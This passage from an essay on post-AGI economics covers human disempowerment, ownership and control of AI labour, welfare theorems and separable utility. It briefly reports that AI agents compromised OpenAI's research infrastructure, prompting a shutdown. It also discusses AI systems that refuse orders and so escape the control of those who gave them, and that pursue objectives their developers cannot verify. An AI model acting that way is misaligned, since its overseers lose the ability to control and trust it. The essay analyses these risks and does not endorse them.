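The simplest reply is that people can own the machines. Tabarrok expects them to, and an owner doesn't need a wage. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues in an essay that ownership is not enough when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In terms of Christiano's model, the entrepreneurs started with little and grew much faster. The model is therefore consistent with either the fall or the survival of an old elite, and it doesn't predict who will grow fastest. It does suggest that giving everyone an equal share of AI capital once won't keep influence equal, because people who live on their dividends will lose influence to people who reinvest them.

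Shares also protect people only if someone enforces the rights that come with them. *The benevolence of the butcher* therefore proposes giving everyone direct control through a piece of a cryptographic key needed for every order to an AGI. No single holder should be able to freeze the country, but thousands or millions acting together should have real power. Cryptographers can already divide a key so that any sufficiently large group of holders can use it. The harder problem is preventing anyone from building a second system that doesn't require the key. The essay tentatively favours a less exotic option, which is to build AI systems that act only under human direction. According to the essay, this would mean deliberately holding the technology back, and it is hard to see how such an arrangement would stay stable.

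Voting doesn't depend on working either. Pensioners in democracies do no paid work, and governments still try hard to please them. It isn't clear how far this example applies to a post-AGI economy, because pensioners live among workers who expect to draw pensions themselves one day. L Rudolf L regards democracy as the best thing people have in their favour, but only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. He wants people to secure benevolent institutions now, while governments still need their citizens.

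It might not take much benevolence to keep people comfortable. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times (a roughly 70,000-fold increase), giving 1 per cent of it to people abroad would provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. That growth is absurd by today's standards, but an economy that doubled every few months would achieve it within several years. This answers the worry about poverty, but it doesn't support the claim about control, because the recipients would have no say in the matter.

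A better reply is that well-aligned AI might also protect people from bad orders. Soldiers and officials can do so when they care about the people affected, and they might not have to be human. Robots that refused to fire on a crowd would do the same job as soldiers who refused. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and remain competitive. Such AI could preserve much of what is in the first row of the table after people stopped working.

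But governments and companies may want AI systems because they don't refuse. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials, if the government can control them, won't build power bases of their own or defy orders out of personal conviction. That would appeal to a ruler, but it removes the protection that officials provide when they refuse orders. An AI system that refuses an order is, at that moment, outside the control of the person who gave it. Whoever trains these systems therefore has to choose when the systems should obey their users and when they should protect everyone else, and that choice directs more work than most orders do. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay raises the related concern that if a powerful person depends on a far more intelligent AI system to work out how to get what he wants, the system may be in control.

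Kulveit and colleagues also discuss requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue. They see these mostly as stopgaps. Each measure reduces the gains from AI, so companies and countries have a reason to evade it, and that reason gets stronger as the potential gains grow. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

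### Do institutions serve people now?

Kulveit and colleagues assume that modern institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want, though they don't claim the alignment is complete or just. Some critics reject this assumption. One cites a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which covers 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002. Gilens and Page conclude that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lose. The critic also worries that people are becoming less able to notice that things are going wrong. The share of US adults in the lowest literacy bands of an international survey rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023.

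If this is right, people have less control to lose than *Gradual Disempowerment* implies, and AI would not be the only reason they lack it. But the loss of work may then be more dangerous. Americans got schools, roads and rising incomes in the decades before the study even though, on this account, their votes counted for little against organised interests. One explanation is that employers and the state needed them, in which case these gains came mostly from implicit alignment, and little would replace it. Another is that elites and ordinary citizens often wanted the same things. The two explanations predict different futures, but the study can't distinguish between them because everyone in it lived in an economy that ran on human labour.

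### Doing and directing inside AI companies

AI companies are among the first workplaces where machines might do most of the work while people direct it. Most tests of AI systems measure only how well they carry out work. One benchmark, for example, tests whether a system can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data, after someone else has chosen the question and decided that it was worth answering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on this benchmark rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

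OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Until June, it had used less agent work than human work. OpenAI states that people still choose what the company researches and which findings are worth following up, and that they make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying its systems.

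The data fit that statement without proving it. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code can take many thousands of lines, so agents could make many decisions without raising that fraction much. The figures on intervention are more persuasive. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But this count does not separate fixing a bug from changing the goal.

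An AI system could lead whole projects and still be like the foreman who passes on the owner's goals, as long as people set those goals and understood what they were approving. Reviewers may not have enough time to understand the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work as Claude, its AI model, writes more of the code. A company in that position can slow down, hire more reviewers, or review less, and its competitors' choices will affect which of these options are practical.

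The ability to stop the work is a more direct test of control than any share of tokens. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. On 7 August it tightened the rules for a model called Astra because preliminary evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Other models used about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Managers could therefore halt a line of work, but most of the labour moved elsewhere in the company.

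In OpenAI's account, its own staff set the priorities. OpenAI also holds that AGI must be democratically governed, which would give a say to people who neither work at the company nor own any of it. Its measurements cover only how work is divided between its researchers and their agents.

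## What the economy produces, and for whom it counts as valuable

People could direct all of an economy's work and still get little good from it. Standard economics explains how work normally benefits people. Firms seek profit and pay it to their owners, who spend it on things they want and are better off for having them. Workers do the same with their wages. On this view, the steel and software an economy makes get their value from what people eventually consume.

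National statistics follow the same logic. The UN Statistics Division's *Use of income accounts*, a chapter of the international rules for measuring economies, defines a consumption good as one that households, governments or certain non-profit bodies use to satisfy people's needs or wants directly. Companies other than central banks have no final consumption, so the electricity that runs a bakery's oven counts as an input to bread, while the electricity that lights a family's kitchen counts as consumption.

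### Where the links can break

An AI-run firm might not seek profit. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers can't be sure which objectives their AI agents pursue. If the firm does make a profit, it might reinvest the money forever rather than pay it to anyone. People who do receive money might rely on a shopping agent that buys the wrong things. Even if the agent buys exactly what they ordered, those purchases might be bad for them.

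AI systems could also become consumers. If a system with goals of its own earns money and spends it on computing power, the UN rules treat this as a company buying inputs or investing. But if the system wants the computing power for its own sake, as a family might want a garden, it is unclear what the computing power is an input to.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, avoids this problem by describing people and machines in the same terms. Both supply work, and both "absorb" resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply:

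human absorption + machine absorption = output

"Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek writes in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, and he holds that the two serve the same economic function. As long as machines are unproductive, they compete with people for resources, but more productive machines can support a larger human population. The division of resources then depends on what the AI systems own at the start, how productive and patient they are, and whether they can take resources outside the market. Korinek concludes that an economy run by and for machines is possible, even if the machines aren't conscious.

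His equation shows where resources go, but not whether anyone benefits. A computer virus also uses resources, but few people would count its electricity use as a gain. In *I Shop Therefore I Am*, Manzotti (2022) asks whether artificial consumers could help to increase GDP. Statisticians could produce that increase by reclassifying some of the electricity that servers use, but this alone wouldn't make anybody better off.

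### What happens to the other 850 units

A hypothetical economy produces 100 units a year after replacing worn-out equipment, and its people consume all 100. AI raises output to 1,000. Human consumption rises to 150, and AI systems choose how to spend the other 850. For simplicity, the population stays the same and nobody consumes less than before.

If the 850 units are investment for people, this is a rich society with a very high saving rate. Suppose the investment builds power stations and laboratories that yield 10 per cent a year. If people receive the yield, their consumption rises by 85 units, to 235, and would keep rising with further investment. If the AI systems reinvest every yield instead, output grows but people's consumption stays at 150. Whether a power station is an investment for people therefore depends on who eventually gets what it produces.

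The 850 could also be waste, even if all of it goes into working machinery. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy that uses hardware and a fixed supply of electricity to make either consumption goods or more hardware. The hardware has to be replaced every period, so people consume whatever output remains after that. An efficient economy adds hardware only until one more unit would add exactly one unit of output. To illustrate, suppose output is 100*H* ÷ (1 + *H*), where *H* is the amount of hardware:

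| Hardware | Output | Left for people after replacing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 81 |
| 49 | 98 | 49 |
| 99 | 99 | 0 |

Output rises at every step, while people go from plenty to nothing.

Ely and Szentes describe how a market could end up in the last row. Each machine's software determines how much of its output becomes new machines, which run the same software. Occasionally a small error produces a machine that makes slightly too many copies. If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for such machines, and firms would phase them out. If buyers have only noisy evidence of performance, they can hardly distinguish a slightly faulty machine from a good one, so the faulty machine's price barely falls even though it multiplies faster. For small enough errors, the advantage in copying always outweighs the lower price, so the only stable outcome is that machines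 make nothing but more machines.

People own the firms and the electricity the whole time, so the result doesn't require AI systems to seize any property. It does assume that nobody intervenes from outside the market. Consumers in the model do little except prefer more consumption to less, whereas real people would probably demand a recall long before they ran out of food. The model doesn't specify how long the process takes. It is best read as a warning that ownership and the profit motive may not be enough to protect people, since a recall would depend on people still having the power to order one.

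The assessment changes again if the AI systems' welfare counts and the 850 units are their consumption. If they benefit from a unit as much as a person does, the economy provides 1,000 units of beneficial consumption, of which people get 15 per cent. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds might benefit far more than people from the same resources. If they benefited ten times as much, moving 50 units from them to people would give people 50 units of benefit and take 500 from the digital minds. Anyone who judges an economy by total welfare might then conclude that people consume too much. The paper argues that rejecting total welfare as the standard doesn't fully avoid the problem, because digital minds could still have stronger moral claims to state aid or scarce resources.

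How an AI system spends its money doesn't show whether its welfare matters morally. Ruan would not give current systems moral weight merely because they act in markets, and leaves the question to a separate, precautionary process. Until that question is answered, production figures can't show whether the economy wastes 85 per cent of its output or none of it.

### The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics

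People in the example consume more than before, and none of them consumes less, so for them the change is an improvement even if the 850 is waste. Economists also use a stricter standard, Pareto efficiency, which an economy meets when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics states that competitive markets meet this standard under certain conditions:

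- Everything that affects anyone's welfare has a price or a clear owner, so there are no unpriced side effects such as pollution.
- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none of them is large enough to set prices.
- People have well-defined preferences and choose the best option they can afford.
- There is always some small change in what a person has that would make her better off.

To prove this, suppose another arrangement made Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new basket of goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than the old ones. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at current prices, so the economy can't supply the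 new baskets.

An economy in which one person owns almost everything can be Pareto efficient, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a fair result. The theorem does imply that if the 850 is waste in a competitive economy, one of its conditions has failed. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers can't tell the machines apart, so a machine's price doesn't fully reflect what it will do.

### Perrier's objection

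Perrier argues that the theorem assumes a sharp line between autonomous agents, who make choices and whose welfare counts, and instruments, which make no choices and have no welfare that counts. That is reasonable for an economy of bakers and ovens, but AI systems could blur the line, so Perrier replaces it with four categories. Tools and delegates have no welfare that counts, though delegates make choices on people's behalf. An agent is an AI system whose welfare counts because it directs its own economic affairs, and a welfare subject is one whose welfare counts on other grounds, such as sentience.

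Someone has to assign these categories before trading starts. The theorem doesn't determine which assignment is right, but whether the economy is efficient depends on it. If the systems in the example are tools and the 850 does nothing for people, the economy is inefficient, because some of the 850 could go to people without making anyone who counts worse off. If the systems are welfare subjects, the same economy may be efficient, because taking resources from them harms someone.

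Perrier then proves a version of the theorem with further conditions. Any rights that affect people's autonomy must have a price, an owner or legal protection. Delegates must choose what their principals would choose, even if ensuring this requires charging the cost of any divergence to the arrangement. Nobody may manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation, and buyers must be able to check what they are buying. For example, if AI-generated certificates made fake organic flour indistinguishable from the real thing, both would sell at the same price, which would no longer reflect what customers were getting.

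The proof is the old one applied to a longer list of goods, so the result depends mostly on the new conditions. If one of them fails, the economy is no longer guaranteed to be efficient, though it might still be.

Perrier also limits the damage a delegate can do in a well-behaved case. Suppose the shopping agent and its owner score every basket she can afford on the same scale, and their scores never differ by more than 3 points. The agent might overrate the basket it buys by 3 points and underrate her best basket by 3, so she can lose at most 6 points. This is reassuring if the gap is small everywhere, but the gap is hard to measure on baskets nobody has tried.

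One objection is that economists already know about unreliable delegates, unpriced side effects and hidden quality. Perrier agrees, but replies that AGI would make these problems much more common and would let companies engineer people's preferences. The theorem can't confirm that prediction. Real markets never met the classical conditions exactly either, so the new version of the theorem seems most useful as a checklist of what to fix.

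In the standard case, markets can reach any efficient outcome from a suitable starting distribution of resources. This result, the Second Fundamental Theorem, supports letting the AI economy produce as much as it can and then redistributing to people who end up with too little. In a later paper on the theorem, Perrier argues that this remedy may fail after AGI because autonomy rights may not be transferable in the way money is, and beings that can modify themselves may not have stable preferences by which to judge the new distribution.

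### What people ask for and what is good for them

Even a shopping agent that is trying to help can get its owner's preferences wrong. Hadfield and Koh point out that the owner then gets a worse basket of goods at current prices, and that if many agents make mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want. The distortion in prices disappears if markets are large and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Suppose a thousand households use agents that sometimes confuse rye bread with white. If the errors are random, total demand stays about right. But if all the agents run on a model that chooses white bread slightly too often, the local bakery may stop making rye even though the town prefers it.

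Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which agents' mistakes lower market prices by enough to leave consumers better off overall. Errors do more harm in another model they cite, in which AI "clones" search for matches on people's behalf and represent each person with small errors. When enough traits matter, a person does better to meet just two people herself than to let her clone search an unlimited number of other clones.

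Perfect agents would solve these problems, but people can also ask for things that are bad for them. Imagine the town council runs an automated bakery that does exactly what residents vote for. They vote for sweeter bread, delivered to their doors. Ten years later the town has more diabetes, and the shop where retired residents used to meet has closed. The residents never lost control and their values directed the work, but many of them now wish they had asked for something else.

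Economists have a good reason to rely on people's choices anyway. Anyone who overrules those choices needs a theory of the good life, and people disagree about what makes a life good. An AI system that withheld the sweet bread for residents' own good might improve their health, but it would take a decision away from them. A compromise is to ask what people would choose if they were well informed and had time to reflect. But nobody can observe that choice, and whoever predicts it could easily substitute their own preferences.

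People's choices are weaker evidence of their welfare when the system that serves those choices also shapes them. Ruan therefore argues that how much people use or buy from an adaptive AI system should never be the only measure of whether it benefits them. The more a system influences what people want, the more it matters that they can understand the consequences, refuse or leave, and change their minds about their goals. Checking for these abilities doesn't require anyone to decide how much sugar is good for the town, but a person can have all of them and still choose badly.

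### Measuring value by flourishing

Ruan's proposed Flourishing Value Theory defines value as a lasting contribution to the ability of people and communities to live well, within social and planetary limits. Ruan measures that contribution against what would otherwise have happened and takes into account who gains and who loses. Evaluators would report physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being separately before anyone combines them into a score.

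Some losses can't be offset by gains elsewhere. Ruan sets minimum standards for freedom from manipulation, the treatment of minorities, the environment, and basic needs such as health. Cheap entertainment for millions couldn't make up for destroying the health of a few thousand people. In the 1,000-unit example, an evaluator would therefore look beyond the rise in human consumption from 100 to 150 and ask how the extra 50 units were distributed, what people could have had instead, and whether they could still influence the AI systems.

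Ruan illustrates the theory with two firms that install identical AI systems, halve the human hours needed for each unit of output and increase their profits. One lays people off quickly and pays most of the gains to shareholders. The other shares its profits, protects incomes and shortens the working week. Their productivity figures look alike, but Ruan's assessment can favour the second firm. (Some of the difference depends on what work does for people besides paying them.)

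Ruan would keep GDP as a measure of production and add other accounts to it. GDP rises when a company pays to repair the damage from a cyberattack, and when a family replaces unpaid care with a paid platform, whether or not anyone is better off. Measuring flourishing directly is much harder, though, and Ruan's theory doesn't yet have a formula or an empirical test.

One difficulty is that the ranking of policies can depend on how outcomes are weighted. Suppose one policy improves health by 6 points and worsens relationships by 2, while another improves health by 1 and relationships by 2. With equal weights, the first policy scores higher, by 4 points to 3. If relationships count double, the second scores higher, by 5 to 2. Ruan proposes disclosing the weights, checking whether the ranking holds under reasonable changes to them, and accepting that some options can't be ranked. This is honest,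 but a government with one budget must still choose between the options that can't be ranked.

A baseline may be even harder to find. A company can introduce AI in some offices before others and compare the results, but there is no second world economy without AGI for comparison. And once an indicator affects budgets, people have a reason to improve the indicator instead of what it is supposed to measure. Ruan recommends independent audits and a mix of measures, but concedes that these can only reduce the problem.

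Ruan also takes the charge of paternalism seriously, but replies that relying on preferences isn't neutral, since choices depend on what people own and on the institutions that shaped them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a panel measuring spiritual well-being would do better. Ruan wants democratic procedures to set the standards, but acknowledges that governments, companies, experts or majorities could capture them.

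The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2026) makes a more modest recommendation, which is to use GDP alongside household disposable income adjusted for "social transfers in kind", the value of government services such as health care and schooling. If people in the example received only the 150 units they consumed, this measure would rise by half while output rose tenfold, and we could see the gap without any theory of flourishing. But the gap would be the same whether the 850 was waste or the consumption of digital minds, and whether people were glad of their extra 50 units or had been manipulated into wanting them.

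## What it means for a utility function to be separable

Household income measures what people receive but not what they do all day, even when it includes the value of public services. Leaving out what they do makes sense if their preferences are separable, so that bread does a person as much good after a day of baking as after a day of rest. Economists use "separable" in a weak sense and a much stronger one, but in either sense a person with separable preferences can still love her job.

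### Weak separability

Suppose a household buys rye bread, white bread and petrol. Its preferences for bread are weakly separable from petrol if its ranking of all combinations of the two breads doesn't depend on how much petrol it has. For example, if it prefers two rye loaves and one white loaf over one rye and two white when its tank is empty, it has the same preference when the tank is full.

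Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives the example of a commuter choosing between a car and a bicycle. She prefers the car if she has ten gallons of petrol, enough to drive to work all week, but the bicycle if she has none. Her ranking of vehicles depends on how much petrol she has, so vehicles aren't separable from petrol.

According to Frondel and Schmidt (2008), in *Separability*, Masazo Sono and Wassily Leontief introduced the concept independently in the 1940s. Both were working on aggregation, the problem of when economists can treat many goods as one. The Leontief–Sono condition is about trade-offs. Suppose the household would give up two white loaves for one more rye loaf. Economists call this exchange rate the marginal rate of substitution, and it equals

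(extra utility from a little more rye) ÷ (extra utility from a little more white bread)

Bread is separable from petrol if the value of a rye loaf relative to a white one stays the same when the amount of petrol changes. Petrol can still affect the value of both loaves. Suppose a rye loaf is worth two white ones. If a full tank lets the household drive to restaurants and halves the value of every loaf, a rye loaf is still worth two white ones, so the condition holds.

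Bergstrom proves that preferences are weakly separable exactly when the utility function can take the form

utility = F(f(rye, white), petrol)

where F rises with f. The inner function f measures "bread" as a single quantity. To find it, fix petrol at any amount and let f be the household's utility from each combination of breads at that amount. The ranking of breads is the same at every other amount of petrol, so this f ranks them correctly everywhere.

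Separability can hold in only one direction. A household might rank breads the same way whatever the topping, but prefer butter to cheese on rye and cheese to butter on white. Bread is then separable from toppings, but not vice versa. Work and its results can also be separable in only one direction.

### Additive separability

A utility function is additively separable if it is a sum of parts, each depending on its own good:

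utility = v₁(rye) + v₂(white) + v₃(petrol)

Under additive separability, the value of a loaf doesn't depend on petrol, whereas under weak separability petrol could halve it. In their entry on *Separability*, Blackorby, Primont and Russell (2018) call the weak condition "much weaker" than the additive one.

It can be hard to tell from a utility function's formula whether the preferences it represents are additively separable. In Bergstrom's example, 1 + x + y + xy, the last term looks like an interaction between the two goods. But the expression equals (1 + x)(1 + y), and its logarithm is the sum ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y). The function and its logarithm rank every combination of the two goods in the same order, so they represent the same preferences, which are therefore additively separable.

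Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, established when such a sum exists. For continuous preferences over three or more goods that matter to the person, it exists exactly when every group of goods is separable from the rest. With two goods this isn't enough, and the preferences must also pass a consistency test. Take the function x + y + xy². It gives 3 to both the pair (1, 1) and the pair (3, 0), and 17 to both (3, 2) and (8, 1). If the values of the two goods simply added up, then

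v₁(1) + v₂(1) = v₁(3) + v₂(0)

v₁(3) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(1)

Adding these equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves v₁(1) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(0), so the person should also be indifferent between (1, 2) and (8, 0). But the function gives 7 to one and 8 to the other, and therefore no change of scale can turn it into a sum. (Debreu's own test for two goods, which Wakker (1991) describes in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, is called the hexagon condition and is somewhat weaker than this one.)

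### The usual utility function for work

When economists model work, they often use an additive function of two things:

U(C, H) = u(C) − v(H)

C is consumption in dollars a day, H is hours worked a day, u rises with C, and v rises with H. Suppose u(C) is the square root of C and v(H) is H² ÷ 16. A woman who works eight hours and spends $100 a day has a utility of u(C) − v(H) = 10 − 4 = 6. If a machine takes over her job and she still gets the $100, her utility rises to 10. She would be as well off as before on $36 a day without working, since the square root of 36 is 6.

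This function rests on three assumptions. The first is that hours are the only feature of her work that matters, so an hour spent baking bread for the town lowers her utility as much as an hour spent baking bread that will be thrown away. The second is that working more hours always makes her worse off if her consumption stays the same. The third is separability, which means that how much an hour of work lowers her utility doesn't depend on what she consumes, and the value of what she consumes doesn't depend on how long she worked.

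Under the first two assumptions, replacing her labour while maintaining her income can only help her, whether or not her job gave her a sense of purpose. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) predicts that its questions about work and meaning will be unfamiliar to most traditional economists who study technology and jobs. Anyone trained on this function would have had little reason to ask them.

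### Effort and result

Ruth is a baker who wants her town to have a really good rye bread. Finding the recipe would take months of trial loaves. Either the town ends up with the recipe or it doesn't, and either Ruth puts in the months or she doesn't. Her utilities are:

| | No recipe | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth makes no effort | 0 | 2 |
| Ruth makes the effort | −1 | 5 |

Ruth prefers having the recipe whether she stays at home (by 2 points) or works (by 6 points), so results are separable from effort. But effort isn't separable from results, because working makes her 1 point worse off without the recipe and 3 points better off with it.

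Suppose effort and the recipe together are worth 5 to Ruth. An economist who measures them separately finds −1 for effort alone and 2 for the recipe alone, and adds them to predict 1 for both. Automation then looks better, because an AI system that finds the recipe while Ruth rests gives her 2. But it actually leaves her 3 points worse off than having both. The 4 points missing from the prediction are the interaction between effort and result.

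The economist can't fix this by averaging the value of effort, which is −1 without the recipe and 3 with it. The average is 1, and if effort were always worth 1, Ruth should bake trial loaves even when there is no chance of a recipe. The same reasoning would justify paying people to dig holes and fill them in. Other numbers don't work either, because effort must have the same value in both columns of a sum, and for Ruth its value changes from negative to positive. Changing the scale, as the logarithm did above, doesn't help because it can't change which of two situations she prefers.

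The standard theorems don't cover Ruth's case. As *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on All Components* explains, they exclude cases where some of the variables are discrete, and both of Ruth's variables are yes or no. But there are only four situations, so we can see directly that no sum will fit.

Suppose the numbers also describe Ruth's attitude to risk, so that she judges a gamble by its average utility. If she would succeed with probability *p*, and the town would get no recipe if she failed, trying is worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1. This is more than the 2 she gets from automation whenever *p* is above one half, so she would turn down a guaranteed recipe for a slightly better than even chance of finding one herself. The additive values imply that she should never try. Her neighbours, who only want the bread, might agree with the additive values.

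### Valuing work, interaction and changing values

Clara, another baker, enjoys trial baking whether or not it leads anywhere. Effort is worth 1 point to her, the recipe is worth 2, and both together are worth 3, so her preferences are additively separable. She still loses a point if automation stops her from baking. She could avoid that loss by continuing to bake beside the machine, or make up for it with something else worth a point to her. But if Ruth's 5 points depend on her effort having produced the recipe, she can't recover them by rediscovering what the machine already found.

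Removing Clara's work harms her even though her utility function is separable. Separability means only that we can work out her loss without knowing what else she has. It fails only when the value of work depends on what else a person has, as it does for Ruth. Objections to automation that begin "but people like their work" are often about people like Clara, and economists can answer them by adding a term to the function, while an objection like Ruth's requires a non-separable function.

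Changing values cause a separate problem. Suppose that ten years after retiring, Ruth no longer cares who finds the recipe. She now only dislikes the effort, and the recipe and her effort together are worth only 1. Automation made her 3 points worse off by her old function but 1 point better off by her new one, which is additive. Each function correctly describes her values at the time, and we can't decide which to use by checking whether it is separable.

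Economists can sometimes treat a change like this as an ordinary interaction by writing one function for Ruth's whole life, in which the value of baking at sixty depends on how much she baked at fifty. The standard additive model of choice over time doesn't allow that dependence. Bergstrom's version applies the same function in every period, with a constant discount for each period of delay, and leaves the effects of aging as a question for his students. A function for a whole life also works only if Ruth has one stable ranking of lives, and she may rank them differently at fifty and at sixty.

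### Who should stop working first?

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use separable utility to work out how a society should phase out labour as machines replace it. Each person's utility is

u(*c* − *c*₀) + v(1 − *ℓ*)

where *c* is consumption, *c*₀ is the amount needed to survive, and *ℓ* is the share of her time spent working. The second term is the value of leisure, so this is the usual function with the benefit of free time in place of the cost of work. Some models assume for convenience that the first moment of work costs nothing, which guarantees that people always work a little, however low the wage. Korinek and Juelfs drop that assumption, so the best amount of work can be zero.

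In the model, a planner can assign work and income to everyone without worrying about incentives. The planner maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, weighted equally, and total consumption can't exceed what people and machines produce.

This planner gives everyone the same consumption, because if consumption were unequal, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one would raise total utility. It assigns work unequally, because losing the first hour of leisure lowers everyone's utility by the same amount, but some people produce more in that hour. As machines make society richer, extra goods add less to utility, and eventually the least productive worker's output adds less than her leisure would. Korinek and Juelfs describe such people as having a comparative advantage in enjoying leisure.

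The rule becomes simple if u and v are both natural logarithms and each unit of human output adds one unit to the total. A person should then work only if what she could produce by working all the time exceeds everyone's consumption above subsistence (the surplus). If three people could produce 8, 30 and 100 units, all three should work when the surplus is 5. Only the two most productive should work when it is 20, only the most productive when it is 50, and nobody when it is above 100.

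People who stop working consume as much as those who keep working, so the least productive end up better off than the most productive. A planner could avoid this by giving more weight to some people's welfare, so that they consume more and work less. But the weights needed to justify today's inequality are large. Korinek and Juelfs note that Americans at the 90th percentile consume about four times as much as those at the 10th, and calculate that this would be optimal only if the planner gave the better-off group's welfare 16 times as much weight.

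### How job satisfaction enters

Korinek and Juelfs then add the benefits of work other than pay, such as identity, structure and meaning. Economists call these amenities. The utility function becomes

u(*c* − *c*₀) + v(1 − *ℓ*) + x(*αℓ*)

where *α* is the satisfaction a person gets from each unit of work. It is negative for someone whose job is dangerous or miserable. A person should now keep working if either her productivity or her satisfaction is high enough, so the planner starts with people who are low on both.

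To continue the example, let x be the logarithm of 1 + *αℓ*. A person should then stop working if their productivity is below (1 − *α*) times the surplus. Suppose two people could each produce 30 units, but the first gets no satisfaction from work (*α* = 0) and the second has an *α* of 0.5. At a surplus of 40, the first person's threshold is 40 and the second's is 20, so the planner excuses the first and keeps the second working until the surplus passes 60. If the second person's *α* were above 1, she should never stop, however rich society became and even if she produced nothing.

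They also ask how much income would make a worker willing to give up her job. If the job has no amenities, that income is less than her wage, because she gains leisure by quitting. If she enjoys the job enough, it is more than her wage. For some people no income would be enough, and an additive utility function can describe them too. Suppose consumption can never give a person more than 10 points of utility, and she now gets 9 from consumption and a net 3 from work. Without a job she could get at most 10 points, which is less than the 12 she has now.

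Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup report that nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide are not engaged at work, and suggest that these people could be fully compensated for losing their jobs with less than their wage. That may not follow, since an employee who is bored by her tasks might still value her colleagues or her routine.

### What the result depends on

Different parts of the result rely on different kinds of separability. The planner's objective is additive across people. In Bergstrom's example of such an objective, the trade-off between bananas for George and bananas for Hazel doesn't depend on how happy Isobel is.

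The equal division of consumption assumes that each person's utility is separable between consumption and leisure. If free time made goods more enjoyable, as it plausibly does for travel, the planner would give more goods to people who had stopped working.

The order in which people stop working doesn't depend on whether their preferences are separable, at least if they differ only in productivity. Suppose the more productive of two people worked less. The planner could swap their consumption and their hours. Because the two have the same preferences and the same weight, the sum of utilities wouldn't change, but output would rise. The planner could use the extra output to make somebody better off.

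The assumption about job satisfaction matters most for people like Ruth. In the function above, satisfaction depends on how much a person works and how much she likes it, but not on whether the work achieves anything. That is why someone with a high enough *α* should keep working even when she produces nothing. Suppose instead that a baker's *α* is 1.2 while the town depends on her bread and 0.2 once machines bake it better. Before the change she should never stop working, but afterwards she should stop as soon as her output falls below 0.8 times the surplus. The planner would be right to excuse her, but she would lose the satisfaction she used to get from baking and might be worse off than before.

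Work can also benefit other people, for example through social connections or political stability, and Korinek and Juelfs add a separate term for these collective benefits. In a footnote, they note that a richer version could include interactions between individual and collective amenities. They would subsidise work where people overlook its benefits to others or to themselves, but they conjecture that society could eventually find better ways to provide those benefits. This seems more likely for a daily routine, which a club or a class could also provide, than for the satisfaction of doing something other people need.

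### Why economists assume separability

If a shopper's preferences for clothes are separable from everything else, the shopper can set a clothes budget and then choose the clothes without thinking about petrol. Blackorby and colleagues show that separability is equivalent to being able to decentralise decisions in this way. Separability also makes demand easier to estimate. With 20 goods, 190 pairs might interact, and few datasets are rich enough to estimate all those interactions. In *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis*, Uzawa and Goldman (1964) consider the implications of separability to be of primary importance for empirical work on demand.

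The textbook chapter *Homotheticity and Separability* warns that assuming separability has economic consequences and is only sometimes appropriate, whereas routine assumptions such as continuity usually have little effect. Economists can test for separability using data on what people buy. *Maintaining and Testing Separability in Demand Systems* used US data and found support for the separability assumptions that economists commonly make about food and meat.

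Even where there is an interaction, ignoring it does little harm if the changes are small. Suppose effort and results can vary continuously from 0 to 1, and Ruth's utility is

2 × result − effort + 4 × effort × result

This matches her table at all four corners. An economist who measured small changes from full effort and a full result would find that effort is worth 3 points per unit and results 6. If both fall by a tenth, adding these effects predicts a loss of 0.90, and the true loss is 0.86. If both fall to zero, the predicted loss is 9 and the true loss is 5. The error depends on the product of the two changes, so making each change ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large.

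If only one of the two changes, the prediction is exact in this example. An additive function can therefore work well for studying a modest pay rise or a slightly shorter week, even if people's preferences resemble Ruth's. But a post-AGI economy could cut hours from forty a week to none and multiply consumption at the same time. Economists would be predicting the effect from data on people who nearly all lived in households that depended on work.

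## Goods whose value depends on a person having made them

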